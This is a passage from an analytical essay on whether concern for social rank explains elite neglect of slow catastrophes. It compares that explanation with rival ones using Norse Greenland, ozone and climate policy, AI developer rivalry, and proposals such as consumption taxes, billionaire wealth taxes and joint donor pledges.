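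Chuck Collins, who campaigns against inequality, argues in YES! Magazine's *To Billionaire Doomsday Preppers* that rising seas and forest fires would eventually reach billionaires' refuges too. If the rich came to agree and then began paying for prevention, that would suggest the hope of escape had been holding them back.

### Free-riding, short horizons and disbelief

Three other explanations for inaction apply to people at every income. Diamond's examples include fishermen who take the last fish because somebody else will if they don't. Logging companies lease a forest, clear it and move to another country, so they have no stake in the forest's future. A friend of Diamond's visited Washington after the 2000 elections and found leaders discussing only problems that might become disasters within 90 days.

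Disbelief can be honest. Diamond points out that nobody could see nutrients leaching out of a field before chemists learned to measure them. Disbelief is harder to interpret when the evidence is public, because people doubt a threat more readily if believing in it could mean losing money, power or rank. Concern for status may therefore sometimes cause the disbelief, rather than being a separate explanation for inaction.

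### Learning what to worry about from other people

Yoon and Yang offer an explanation with no elite in it at all. In their model, people decide how much to worry about a problem partly from experience and partly from how worried others seem to be. The share of a group that worries moves towards

(1 − s) × severity + s × (concern among others, exaggerated towards the majority view)

where s is how much people rely on others. It is low for the economy, because everyone can see prices and wages, and high for climate change, which is hard to judge from personal experience.

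In a simplified version of the model, people treat any majority view in their own group as unanimous, and the country is divided into two equal groups that ignore each other. The economy and climate change both have a severity of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of people would worry about each if they relied on experience alone. The weight people give to their group's view, s, is 0 for the economy, so 70 percent of both groups worry about it. For climate change, s is 0.8. Concern settles at 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8, or 94 percent, in a group where most people already worry, and at 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percent, in a group where most don't. If the country has one group of each kind, 54 percent of people worry about climate change, which is a majority but still fewer than the 70 percent who worry about the economy.

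Both groups respond worse to threats that grow slowly, because they start out unconcerned and keep reassuring themselves. If s is 0.4 in the simplified version, severity has to reach 0.83 before experience alone worries more than half of a group and the majority view changes. Yoon and Yang's simulations show a similar delay, which gets longer as people rely more on others. More contact between the groups corrects the problem, but only above a threshold, so modest efforts at dialogue may achieve nothing.

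The model matches American opinion only roughly, and the gap between how much people worry about the climate and how much priority they give it may have a simpler cause. They can worry about it and still think the government should deal with jobs first. But the model shows that a society can neglect a slow catastrophe even if no one wants to be richer than anyone else.

### What would separate the explanations

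| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Concern for rank | Resistance is strongest where acting would put people behind their peers, even if they own nothing that reform threatens |
| Insulation from harm | Elites act once the harm reaches them, even if it hurts all of them equally |
| Threatened property | Owners of the harmful assets resist, equally rich people with other assets don't, and compensation ends the resistance |
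| Threatened power | Elites accept a loss of relative wealth if they keep power, and block changes that would enrich them if they might lose it |
| Private escape | People with refuges support prevention less than equally rich people without them |
| Free-riding | People refuse even when nobody can compare them with their peers, but pay if their own payment decides the outcome |
| Short horizons | Elites act on sudden threats but not on slow ones with the same costs and benefits |
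| Disbelief | New evidence changes what elites do, although the cost of acting and who bears it stay the same |
| Social learning | Ordinary people give the problem low priority too, and concern differs more by political group than by wealth |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and an oil company's owner might fit most of the rows. The table is most useful when two explanations lead us to expect different things.

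### Kemp and Turchin on collapse

In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer reports Luke Kemp's complaint that writers on collapse have relied on a few cherry-picked cases. Kemp instead compiled the Mortality of States index, or Moros, which records when states began and ended and why scholars think they ended. He also used Seshat, a database of more than 862 past societies, and a related collection of about 150 crises.

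Published counts of the states in Moros vary. Kemp put the number at roughly 440 on The Great Simplification, Wismayer gives 300, and an encyclopedia article on *Goliath's Curse* reports that the book analyses 324 cases. More importantly, only a small fraction of these states collapsed in Kemp's sense, with government, economy and population falling apart together. Kemp said on the podcast that the research covered hundreds of societies broadly and a couple of dozen in depth.

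The firmest statistical result is that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and stayed high after that. Kilian (2025), in *The Cost of Greatness*, quotes Kemp's average lifespans of 326 years for all states and 155 for the largest empires. Neither result is evidence about what rulers wanted.

The evidence about status comes mostly from individual cases. At Çatalhöyük, a town in Turkey settled about 9,000 years ago, houses were similar in size for around a millennium. Then their sizes diverged, estimated inequality doubled within three centuries, and the inhabitants eventually left. Elsewhere Kemp points to bigger pots for feasts, richer graves and grander monuments before a collapse.

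These are reasonable signs of inequality and display, but prosperous societies build monuments too. We can't tell whether these signs foreshadow collapse without knowing how often they appeared in places that then lasted for centuries. Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025), an account of a talk by Kemp, reports that 28 pre-modern states reached 77 percent of the highest possible inequality on average. If nearly all of them were that unequal, inequality alone cannot explain why one fell when another survived. Kemp also acknowledged at the talk that most historical estimates of inequality rely on wages rather than wealth, and Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) notes that almost everyone who lived in these millennia is missing from the historical record.

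Status is only part of Kemp's explanation for why rulers ignored warning signs. On the podcast, Kemp said that oligarchies contain too many status-seekers, but also too many people who are "buffered" from the threat and would lose from any fundamental change. At the talk, Kemp said that elites see disaster coming but can't adapt because their privileges rest on the structures that cause it. Besides status, then, Kemp points to insulation, property and power. Kemp also cites work by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who found that societies with more inclusive politics coped better with past changes in climate. This supports premise 4 because it suggests that who decides matters, but it doesn't show why narrow elites decide badly.

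Peter Turchin, who helped to create Seshat, argues that societies become unstable when they produce more people who expect elite positions than there are positions to fill. If there are ten posts, an increase from 11 candidates to 20 raises the number left without one from one to ten. These frustrated candidates have money, education and connections, and some of them turn against the system. Kemp's examples include rebels in imperial China who had failed the civil service examinations.

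In *End Times* (2023), Turchin reports that the number of American households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, grew about tenfold between 1983 and 2019, while the number of senators and presidents stayed the same. Competition for these offices is positional in Hirsch's sense. But people may want high office for the income or to change policy, and Turchin's theory works whatever their motive. It also explains infighting better than it explains refusal to pay. A government whose factions are fighting one another may neglect a slow threat even if no faction has decided that prevention would lower its rank.

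Critics of this kind of history worry about how evidence is coded, especially when it is missing. In 2019 Turchin and co-authors used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods came after the rise of complex societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that, for about 60 percent of the data points, the analysis had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence that people did not believe in them. Turchin and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021 and published a revised analysis that reached a similar conclusion. Anyone counting elite candidates in societies that left few records must also decide how to code missing evidence.

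### Norse Greenland

Norse Greenland is a more useful case than Easter Island because Diamond made a specific claim about its chiefs, and archaeologists have since tested much of the story around it. Easter Islanders cut down their forest partly to move giant statues, but in his 2003 lecture Diamond gives the motive as religion, and Wismayer writes that researchers have since debunked Diamond's account of the island's collapse.

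Norse farmers from Iceland settled in Greenland around 985, and their colony had disappeared by the mid-fifteenth century. In *Collapse* (2005), Diamond argues that they failed to adapt as the climate cooled. Chiefs and clergy imported church bells, stained glass and fine clothes when the colony needed iron and timber. The Norse kept cattle, which were prestigious but badly suited to the climate, and sent men north to hunt walrus in summer, when the farms needed them to make hay. Diamond adds that learning from the Inuit, who thrived there, would have threatened the chiefs' power, prestige and narrow interests.

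That sentence combines status with two rival explanations. Diamond also uses an explanation that doesn't involve status, in which one group profits from damage to everyone else. His example, from a 2005 essay quoted in History News Network's *Why Civilizations Decline*, is the pig farmers who caused the worst erosion in medieval Greenland and Iceland.

The Norse adapted a good deal. In 1999 Jette Arneborg and co-authors analysed the bones of 27 people and found that the share of food from the sea rose from about 20 percent among early settlers to as much as 80 percent near the colony's end. Diamond accepted that the Norse ate seals, but argued that they refused fish. Andrew Dugmore, Thomas McGovern and co-authors argued in 2012 that the communal seal hunt was a successful adaptation, but left the colony dependent on a narrow range of resources and vulnerable when several things went wrong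 at once.

Walrus hunting also looks less like vanity than it once did. Greenlanders had ivory to sell, and it paid for iron, church taxes and the link with Norway. In 2018 Bastiaan Star and co-authors used DNA from walrus skulls found in European towns to show that Greenland was Europe's main source of walrus ivory from the twelfth century. James Barrett and co-authors reported in 2020 that later skulls came from smaller animals, probably caught farther north, which suggests that hunters had depleted the nearer herds. Demand for walrus ivory seems to have fallen at about the same time.

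Other research has identified further threats that the Norse could not have prevented. Boyang Zhao and co-authors found in 2022 that the area around the larger settlement became steadily drier, which would have reduced the hay crop. Marisa Borreggine and co-authors calculated in 2023 that the sea rose by up to about three metres while the Norse lived there and flooded good land near the coast.

Diamond is right that the bishop's farm had room for about a hundred cows, far more than ordinary farms, and that somebody paid for the bells and the glass. But no agreement among chiefs could have stopped the drying, the rising sea or the fall in demand for ivory. The overhunting of walrus comes closest to a slow catastrophe that joint restraint could have averted, but free-riding is enough to explain it. Hunters who needed iron had reason to take the next walrus whether or not they wanted to impress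 anyone. Greenland is weak evidence for the status argument, mostly because the chiefs may not have had a choice that would have saved the colony.

### Ozone and climate change

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Governments also signed a climate convention in 1992, but by 2024 carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than 60 percent.

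Status was probably somewhat more at stake in climate change than in ozone depletion. People show their wealth through large houses, fast cars and distant holidays, which usually produce emissions. Nobody gained standing from the gas inside a refrigerator, and the refrigerator looked the same after manufacturers replaced the gas.

The costs differed far more. Cass Sunstein compared the two problems in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using official and academic estimates. The Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. If no other country had acted, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified, would have cost the country about $325 billion and brought benefits of about $12 billion.

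On these figures, concern for rank would have made no difference to either decision. The calculation crudely treats the United States as one person in the subtraction formula, comparing itself with other countries. It would have refused to act alone on ozone only if its γ had been above 0.98. It would have rejected Kyoto even with a γ of 0, because the treaty cost more than it was worth to the country. Free-riding and cost explain both decisions. More recent estimates of climate damage are much higher and clean energy is much cheaper, so there may now be some climate policies where concern for rank could change the decision.

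Property also mattered more in the climate case. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, made about 2 percent of its revenue from them and could sell substitutes. An oil company depends far more on its main product and has fewer substitutes to sell. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed that Exxon's own scientists had accurately forecast global warming since the 1970s, while the company publicly stressed doubt. Exxon seems to have been protecting an asset more than expressing disbelief.

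Disbelief better explains DuPont's resistance to phasing out CFCs. The company resisted until March 1988, when a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over populated areas as well as Antarctica. Within weeks, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new evidence changed its policy, although the Montreal Protocol and the prospect of selling substitutes had already made the change easier.

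Elites' ability to shield themselves from harm explains less of their inaction than one might expect. Donald Hodel, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, reportedly suggested in 1987 that people could protect themselves from ozone loss with hats and sunglasses. The rich could afford these, but the US government still backed the Montreal Protocol. Short time horizons are no better as a general explanation, since governments agreed to act even though the ozone layer will take until about the middle of this century to recover over most of the world.

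American CFC producers opposed rules that would bind them alone, but in 1986 their trade association accepted international limits that would also bind their European competitors. A concern for rank would lead us to expect this behavior, but so would a concern for profit, because American firms would have lost customers to the Europeans under a rule that applied only to them.

Comparing visible and invisible emissions would be a better test than comparing ozone with climate. People can't see whether their neighbours' electricity comes from wind or coal, so replacing coal doesn't lower anyone's status, whereas giving up flights does. Britain has indeed cut emissions from electricity much faster than emissions from transport. However, cement and steel also do little for their buyers' status, and countries have made slow progress on both because clean alternatives are expensive. Cost therefore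 fits all of these examples, including those that concern for status doesn't fit.

### Rivalry among AI developers

People who build advanced AI have sometimes said that they want to beat their rivals. When Microsoft added AI to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The remark is unusually clear evidence that he wanted recognition, though Microsoft also stood to gain from every customer who left Google.

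People can want to be first for reasons other than status. In a 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Taken at face value, the email expresses a belief about who would be safest. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of their co-founders at OpenAI, wrote to Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They suspected a personal motive but couldn't tell what it was, even though they knew him well. The White House also used the language of winning when it called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but it justified winning by the economic and military benefits.

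All of these motives would lead a developer to resist slowing down alone, and most would make it easier to accept a slowdown that bound every rival. They would lead to different choices if somebody else could win safely. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A developer who mainly wanted a safe outcome could keep such a promise gladly, and one who mainly wanted money could keep it for a share of the profits, but no payment would compensate a developer who wanted above all to be first.

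## Choosing policies for people who care about rank

A government that wants to avert a slow catastrophe has to decide how much to spend and how to get people to pay. Concern for rank affects both decisions. It can justify spending more, but only if most of the people that payers compare themselves with also pay.

### How much to spend on the climate

In 1996 the economist Richard Howarth modelled people who care about pollution and about how their consumption compares with the average. *The Social Contingency of Wants* (Brekke and Howarth, 1998) explains that such an economy needs taxes on both consumption and pollution. The pollution tax should generally be higher than the total that individuals would pay for a cleaner environment, because each person's amount is based on paying alone. Suppose the residents of a city, each thinking only of their own payment, would together give up $50 to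 prevent a tonne of pollution that harms their health. Under the subtraction formula with a γ of 0.5, the best tax is $100 a tonne, because giving up a dollar reduces a person's well-being only half as much when everyone pays.

Brekke and Howarth then added relative consumption to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy, and later developed their argument in a 2002 book. On the best path for the economy, the world warmed by 4.6°C by 2195 with a γ of zero, and by 2.8°C with a γ of 0.75, which they call extreme.

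Almost all of this difference comes from people working less. With a γ of 0.75, people work about 12 hours a week on the best path instead of 38. By 2195, consumption and emissions are both about two-thirds lower, so a dollar of consumption causes about as much pollution as before. This is because DICE treats climate damage as lost output, and concern for rank doesn't make people accept a higher tax to prevent a shared fall in consumption. The result is a better argument for shorter working hours than for a higher carbon tax.

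Davis and Skott instead treat the environment as a separate good. They ask what return a dollar spent on mitigation (cutting emissions) must earn to be as worthwhile as a dollar of ordinary investment. In their example, ordinary investment earns 6 percent a year, so a dollar grows to about $20 in 50 years. The investment also causes about $8 of environmental damage, which leaves $12, equivalent to a return of 5 percent a year.

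If γ is 0.5, half the benefit of the $20 disappears, because other people's consumption has grown too. The damage does not shrink, because the value people place on clean air doesn't depend on how much their neighbours have. Ordinary investment is then worth only about $2, and mitigation needs to return 1.5 percent a year to match it. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

| γ | Value to society of $1 of ordinary investment after 50 years | Yearly return required of mitigation |
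|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.18 | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | $4.15 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | $2.14 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | $0.13 | below zero |

Davis and Skott note that 1.5 percent is almost identical to the rate that critics had called too low in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics. This looks like a coincidence, because the required return changes so much between γ values of 0.4 and 0.6, which are both plausible. The required return also depends on the $8 of damage, without which a γ of 0.5 would lower it only from 6 to 4.6 percent. The example is good evidence that concern for rank strengthens the case for mitigation, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

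Whether a government should make this kind of correction depends on how it has measured the value of the climate. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman find that if researchers asked people what they would pay individually, concern for rank usually raises the best level of spending. If researchers asked what people would pay if everyone had to, their answers already reflect concern for rank, and a further correction would count it twice. This rule fails if people also compare themselves with what others consumed in the past.

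### Discounting and saving

Much of the damage from climate change will occur decades or centuries from now, so the best level of spending also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Economists often calculate it by multiplying the growth rate by a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, then adding a rate for impatience. Martin Weitzman discussed a case in which growth is 2 percent, the multiplier is 2 and impatience is 2 percent, which gives a rate of 6 percent.

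Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that concern for rank can lower this rate. Suppose everyone consumes 100 and γ is 0.5, so each person has 50 left after subtracting half the average. If one person gets 10 percent richer, that person has 60 left, a gain of 20 percent. If everyone gets 10 percent richer, each has 55 left, a gain of 10 percent. Extra consumption therefore loses value half as fast during general growth as an economist would infer from studying individuals, and Weitzman's rate falls from 6 to 4 percent. Preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now justifies spending about $3 today at 6 percent and about $20 at 4 percent.

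The size of this effect depends on how people compare themselves with others. Under the ratio formula, Weitzman's rate falls only to 5 percent and Stern's 1.4 percent doesn't change. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner conclude that the reduction could exceed one or two percentage points, but they know of no good estimates for some of the quantities that determine it.

Arrow and Dasgupta (2009) show in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure* that competition for status need not also make people save too little. Someone who buys a more expensive car today gains rank now but will have less to spend later, and so will rank lower then. If γ stays the same as consumption grows, the two effects cancel exactly, and people save as much as would be best for everyone.

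Arrow and Dasgupta suggest that this helps explain why concern for relative consumption shows up clearly in happiness surveys but much less clearly in what people buy. They cite an early version of a study of the Dutch Postcode Lottery, in which a win had essentially no effect on neighbours' consumption. But the version published in 2011 reported that winners' next-door neighbours did spend more on cars.

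Even if saving is about right, people may work too much or buy the wrong things. Arrow and Dasgupta find that people eventually work and consume more than is best when others can see their consumption but not their leisure. *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption* extends their model to goods that others can't see, and finds that people buy too few of them. Mitigation is similar to these goods, so a government may have good reason to shift spending from cars to cutting emissions without trying to raise total saving.

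### Binding levies and Frank's consumption tax

Davis and Skott surveyed 496 students at the University of Massachusetts to test whether people will pay more under a binding levy. They told the students that a quarter of all species might be extinct by 2100. On average, students asked about paying alone would give up about 4.5 percent of their income to prevent this, while those asked about an equal percentage cut in everyone's income favoured about 5.7 percent. If concern for rank explained the whole difference, γ would be only about 0.2. Davis and Skott acknowledge that a sense of fairness could also explain the difference.

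A third group considered slower growth in everyone's income instead of a cut, and on average favoured a sacrifice equivalent to 10.8 percent. This group's answer options ranged somewhat higher, which probably raised the average. Still, people may care more about whether a levy takes away something they already have than about whether others pay it too.

Frank proposes a progressive consumption tax. Each household would report its income, subtract its savings and a standard deduction, and pay tax on the rest at rates that rise with spending. At a top rate of 100 percent, someone with $300,000 to spend on a car could buy one that costs $150,000 before tax, and so could the other people bidding for the best car.

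The right tax rate depends on how much people care about relative leisure. If they don't care about it at all, a γ of 0.5 for consumption justifies a tax of 100 percent, because an extra dollar of consumption is worth twice as much to the person who gets it as to society. But the Costa Rican students cared about relative vacation time almost as much as about relative income, with a γ of 0.41 compared with 0.45. With those values, a tax of only about 7 percent would correct the balance between work and leisure.

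In Behavioral Scientist, Frank argues that public money for dealing with the climate crisis is lacking partly because the rich expect a tax on all of them to hurt as much as a loss they suffer alone. A critique from the Cato Institute proposes testing Frank's view with a referendum on taxing the rich in which only the rich can vote. If they care only about rank, they should vote for the tax, but the critique predicts a "flaming defeat". That result wouldn't refute Frank, because he expects the rich to misjudge how the tax would affect them. Tracking their satisfaction after such a tax takes effect would be more informative. If Frank is right, their satisfaction should barely fall and their opposition should fade.

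The critique also disputes Frank's evidence that Americans buy large houses to keep up with one another. Frank noted that the median new house grew from 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001, while the median family's real income rose by less than 15 percent. Mortgage rates fell from 12.7 to 7 percent over the same period, so families could afford larger houses whether or not they wanted to keep up with their neighbours.

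Progressive rates can narrow the gaps between rich people a good deal. Suppose two people have $10 billion and $8 billion, and their fortunes grow at the same rate before tax. If the richer person pays an annual wealth tax of 3 percent and the other pays 2 percent, the richer person's lead shrinks from 25 percent to about 2 percent in 20 years. A flat rate would keep the lead at 25 percent.

A consumption tax doesn't directly reduce anyone's lead in wealth, which is also a weakness. If billionaires compete over how much they own rather than what they buy, taxing their purchases leaves that competition intact. The money they save also doesn't help the climate unless someone invests it in mitigation.

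Taxing polluting status goods could even lead more people to compete for status. *Environmental regulation with preferences for social status* (Sartzetakis, Xepapadeas and Yannacopoulos, 2023) models a population in which only some people seek status through such goods, and people tend to adopt whichever attitude leaves its holders better off. Status seekers can be worse off because they buy too much. A tax makes them buy less, which under some conditions improves their well-being relative to everyone else's. More people then become status seekers, which offsets part of the tax's effect. In simulations, the best policy combined the tax with information campaigns against status-seeking. But Sartzetakis and colleagues assume that such campaigns work. Their main example is tobacco control, and smokers had their own health as a reason to quit.

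### The minimum tax on billionaires

The best-known proposal for a binding levy on the very rich comes from the French economist Gabriel Zucman. In a 2024 report for the G20, he recommended that billionaires pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. That November, G20 leaders agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich but did not adopt a minimum rate. In France, the National Assembly passed a version for fortunes above €100 million in February 2025. The Senate rejected it that June, and the Assembly voted against it in October.

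The French version was still a proposal in August 2026, when Timbeau reviewed it in *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?* (2026). Timbeau supports the proposal's aim but argues that a tax on market value gives owners a reason to keep their companies off the market, where nobody can observe what they are worth. Timbeau would instead tax all capital gains when owners sell their assets, give them away or leave them to heirs.

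In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on most of billionaires' wealth (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). With 83 percent of votes counted, 53.8 percent were against it (Inquisitr, 2026, *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects*). Its sponsor, a health workers' union, wanted to spend 90 percent of the revenue on health care. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and the union plans to try again in 2028 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

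Financial interest is enough to explain billionaires' spending against the measure. Someone worth $100 billion would have owed roughly $5 billion, so paying for the entire $378 million campaign alone would have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeat by 8 percentage points. Billionaires who cared about rank also had a reason to oppose the measure, because it would have left them behind equally rich people in Texas or New York.

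California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned that the measure could drive wealthy residents away. After failing to keep it off the ballot, he called for a federal tax instead, according to Accounting Today's *Newsom, billionaires face costly battle as California wealth tax advances* (2026). A federal tax would cover many more of each billionaire's rivals and would be harder to escape, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Congress would also have to approve it, so calling for one may be a convenient way to oppose a state tax.

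Critics of wealth taxes often point to Europe. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* notes that nine European countries have repealed theirs, partly because they were costly to run, and Edwards (2026), in *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, argues that such taxes drive capital abroad. Emigration by the rich may be a smaller problem. Using Scandinavian data, Katrine Jakobsen and co-authors estimated in 2024 that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. If that estimate is right, most of the people a rich person competes with would stay and pay, though someone who cared about beating a particular rival would still be annoyed if that rival left.

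Ordinary voters have also rejected a climate tax that they would not have had to pay. In 2022, Californians voted against raising taxes on incomes above $2 million to fund electric vehicles (Ronayne, 2022, *Environmental groups wanted to hit California’s wealthy with an extra tax*). Very few voters earned that much, so neither concern for their own rank nor reluctance to pay can explain most of the votes against it. Governor Newsom had opposed that measure too, and some voters may have trusted his judgment or doubted that the state would spend the money well.

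### Status for people who contribute

In 1996 the media owner Ted Turner complained to *The New York Times* that the Forbes list of the richest Americans discouraged giving, because the super-rich were afraid to "go down on the list". The magazine *Slate* responded by publishing a list of the largest donors. In 1997 Turner pledged $1 billion to support the United Nations. His complaint is unusually direct support for the premise that the wealthy lose rank when they give money away, although it is one billionaire's opinion about other billionaires.

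Donors respond to how charities recognise them. Many charities list their donors by category, such as everyone who gave between $1,000 and $5,000. William Harbaugh reported in 1998 that alumni of a law school often gave it exactly the minimum for a category, as they would if they wanted the listing. A charity can use this by setting the minimum a little above what people usually give, but some donors who would have given more may then give only the minimum.

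People can gain recognition for a pledge long before they hand over any money. More than 200 of the world's richest people and couples have signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against inequality, reported in 2025 that of the original American signatories still living, only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had fulfilled it. Most of the others had grown richer. They can still fulfill the pledge through bequests, but a pledge to help avert a slow catastrophe should set dates for payment, and its organizers should publish who has met them.

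The best-known evidence that a desire for status can lead people to choose green products comes from experiments by Vladas Griskevicius, Joshua Tybur and Bram Van den Bergh, published in 2010. Students read a story that made them think about status, then chose between a green product and a more luxurious conventional one. In one experiment, the story raised the share choosing the green car from 37 to 55 percent. In further experiments, thinking about status made green products more attractive when people imagined shopping in public but not alone at home, and when the green product cost more than the alternative but not when it cost less. The choices were hypothetical, and reading a short story is a weak substitute for a lifetime of caring about status, so evidence from real purchases is more convincing.

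A 2014 study by Steven Sexton and Alison Sexton examined the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car with an easily recognised shape. Several other hybrids look almost the same as their petrol versions. In Colorado and Washington, the Prius was especially popular in places with greener politics, more so than a general liking for hybrids could explain. The Sextons estimated that buyers were willing to pay between $430 and $4,200 for the car's green image, depending on where they lived. This implies that visible green goods bring status mainly among people who already admire them, and may bring a millionaire little status if his peers prefer sports cars.

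The main risk of using status to motivate people is that it rewards what others can see. A homeowner may put solar panels on the side of the roof that faces the street, even if that side is shaded, and neglect insulation that would save more energy. Similarly, ranking donors by the size of their gifts rewards a gift to an ineffective project as much as an equal gift to an effective one.

Better rankings can reduce this problem. Forbes now also scores the richest Americans by the share of their wealth they have given away. The score excludes money they have only promised, or have put into a foundation that hasn't spent it yet. But it still doesn't measure what the gifts achieve, and nobody may ever know whose money helped to prevent a pandemic or nuclear war.

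### Joint funding agreements

Donors can also agree to pay together, which gives them some of the advantages of a binding levy without a government. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay mainly about the long-term future, illustrates the gain. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. None of them will pay for it alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, the shared good receives a million dollars, which is worth $1,000 to each of them.

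The same reasoning applies to smaller groups. If all 3,300 or so billionaires paid together, any member who valued a dollar of shared protection at more than 1/3,300 of a dollar spent on themselves would benefit. If they compared themselves only with one another and had a γ of 0.5, half that value would be enough, because nobody would fall behind the others.

Conditional pledges reduce free-riding only up to a point. Suppose 100 donors are each asked to pledge $10 million, and the pledges take effect only if at least 80 sign. When 79 have signed, the next donor's decision settles whether the project happens, so that donor has a strong reason to join. Once 80 have signed, the other 20 can benefit without paying, and donors who expect this may wait, hoping to be among them. Requiring all 100 signatures would remove this temptation but let any one donor block the agreement.

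Forethought therefore doubts that voluntary contracts can replace taxes. It is also pessimistic about social norms, which it thinks work best in communities of at most hundreds or thousands of people. Size is less of a problem among billionaires, because there are only a few thousand of them and many know one another. Publishing the names of billionaires who declined to join a contract might put more pressure on them than it would on little-known taxpayers.

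Joint funding on a smaller scale already exists. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier, which committed $925 million to buying carbon removal so that developers would know a market existed. The 77 families advised by the Climate Leadership Initiative gave more than four times as much in total. Neither example shows that joint funding made members give more, because these companies and families may already have been the most eager to give.

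A field experiment by Dean Karlan and John List, published in 2007, provides better evidence on whether a promise by someone else encourages giving. They wrote to about 50,000 previous donors to an American charity and told some of them that another donor would match their gifts. The offer raised the amount donated per letter by 19 percent. Offering $3 for each dollar worked no better than offering $1, so people seem to have responded more to another donor's involvement than to how much the match added to each dollar they gave. Few of these donors were rich, and they may not have compared themselves with the matching donor.

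### Lower inequality

Reducing inequality might weaken competition for status. If the spending of the richest sets a standard for everyone below them, as Bertrand and Morse's findings on household spending suggest, smaller fortunes at the top should relieve the pressure to keep up. People might then object less to paying for shared protection.

Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2004 paper. In their model, people care only about how their spending on a visible good ranks against other people's. When incomes are more equal, a little extra spending overtakes more people. If incomes are $2,000 apart, someone needs roughly $2,000 more to move up one place. If redistribution halves the gaps, the same amount moves that person up two places, so everyone has more reason to compete. The model predicts that many people will spend more on status and that the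 poor will be worse off than people with the same income in a less equal society. A poor person whose own income rises through redistribution could still gain overall.

This prediction depends on people caring only about their rank, and the Essex experiment with digital decals suggests that they usually don't. If people compare themselves with an average, as in the subtraction formula, bunching incomes gives nobody an extra reason to spend. The model may still describe contests with a fixed number of prizes, such as bidding for houses near the best school, where a small lead is enough to win.

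In a 2010 paper, Hopkins and Kornienko distinguished inequality in what people start with from inequality in what they can win. In their model, people try harder when their starting points are more equal, because the contest is closer. Making the prizes more equal makes winning less important, so most people try less hard and are better off. The model therefore suggests that a government that wanted to reduce competition for status would do better to narrow the gap between the rewards of the best and second-best jobs than to make the candidates more alike. There may be other good reasons to give everyone a similar start in life.
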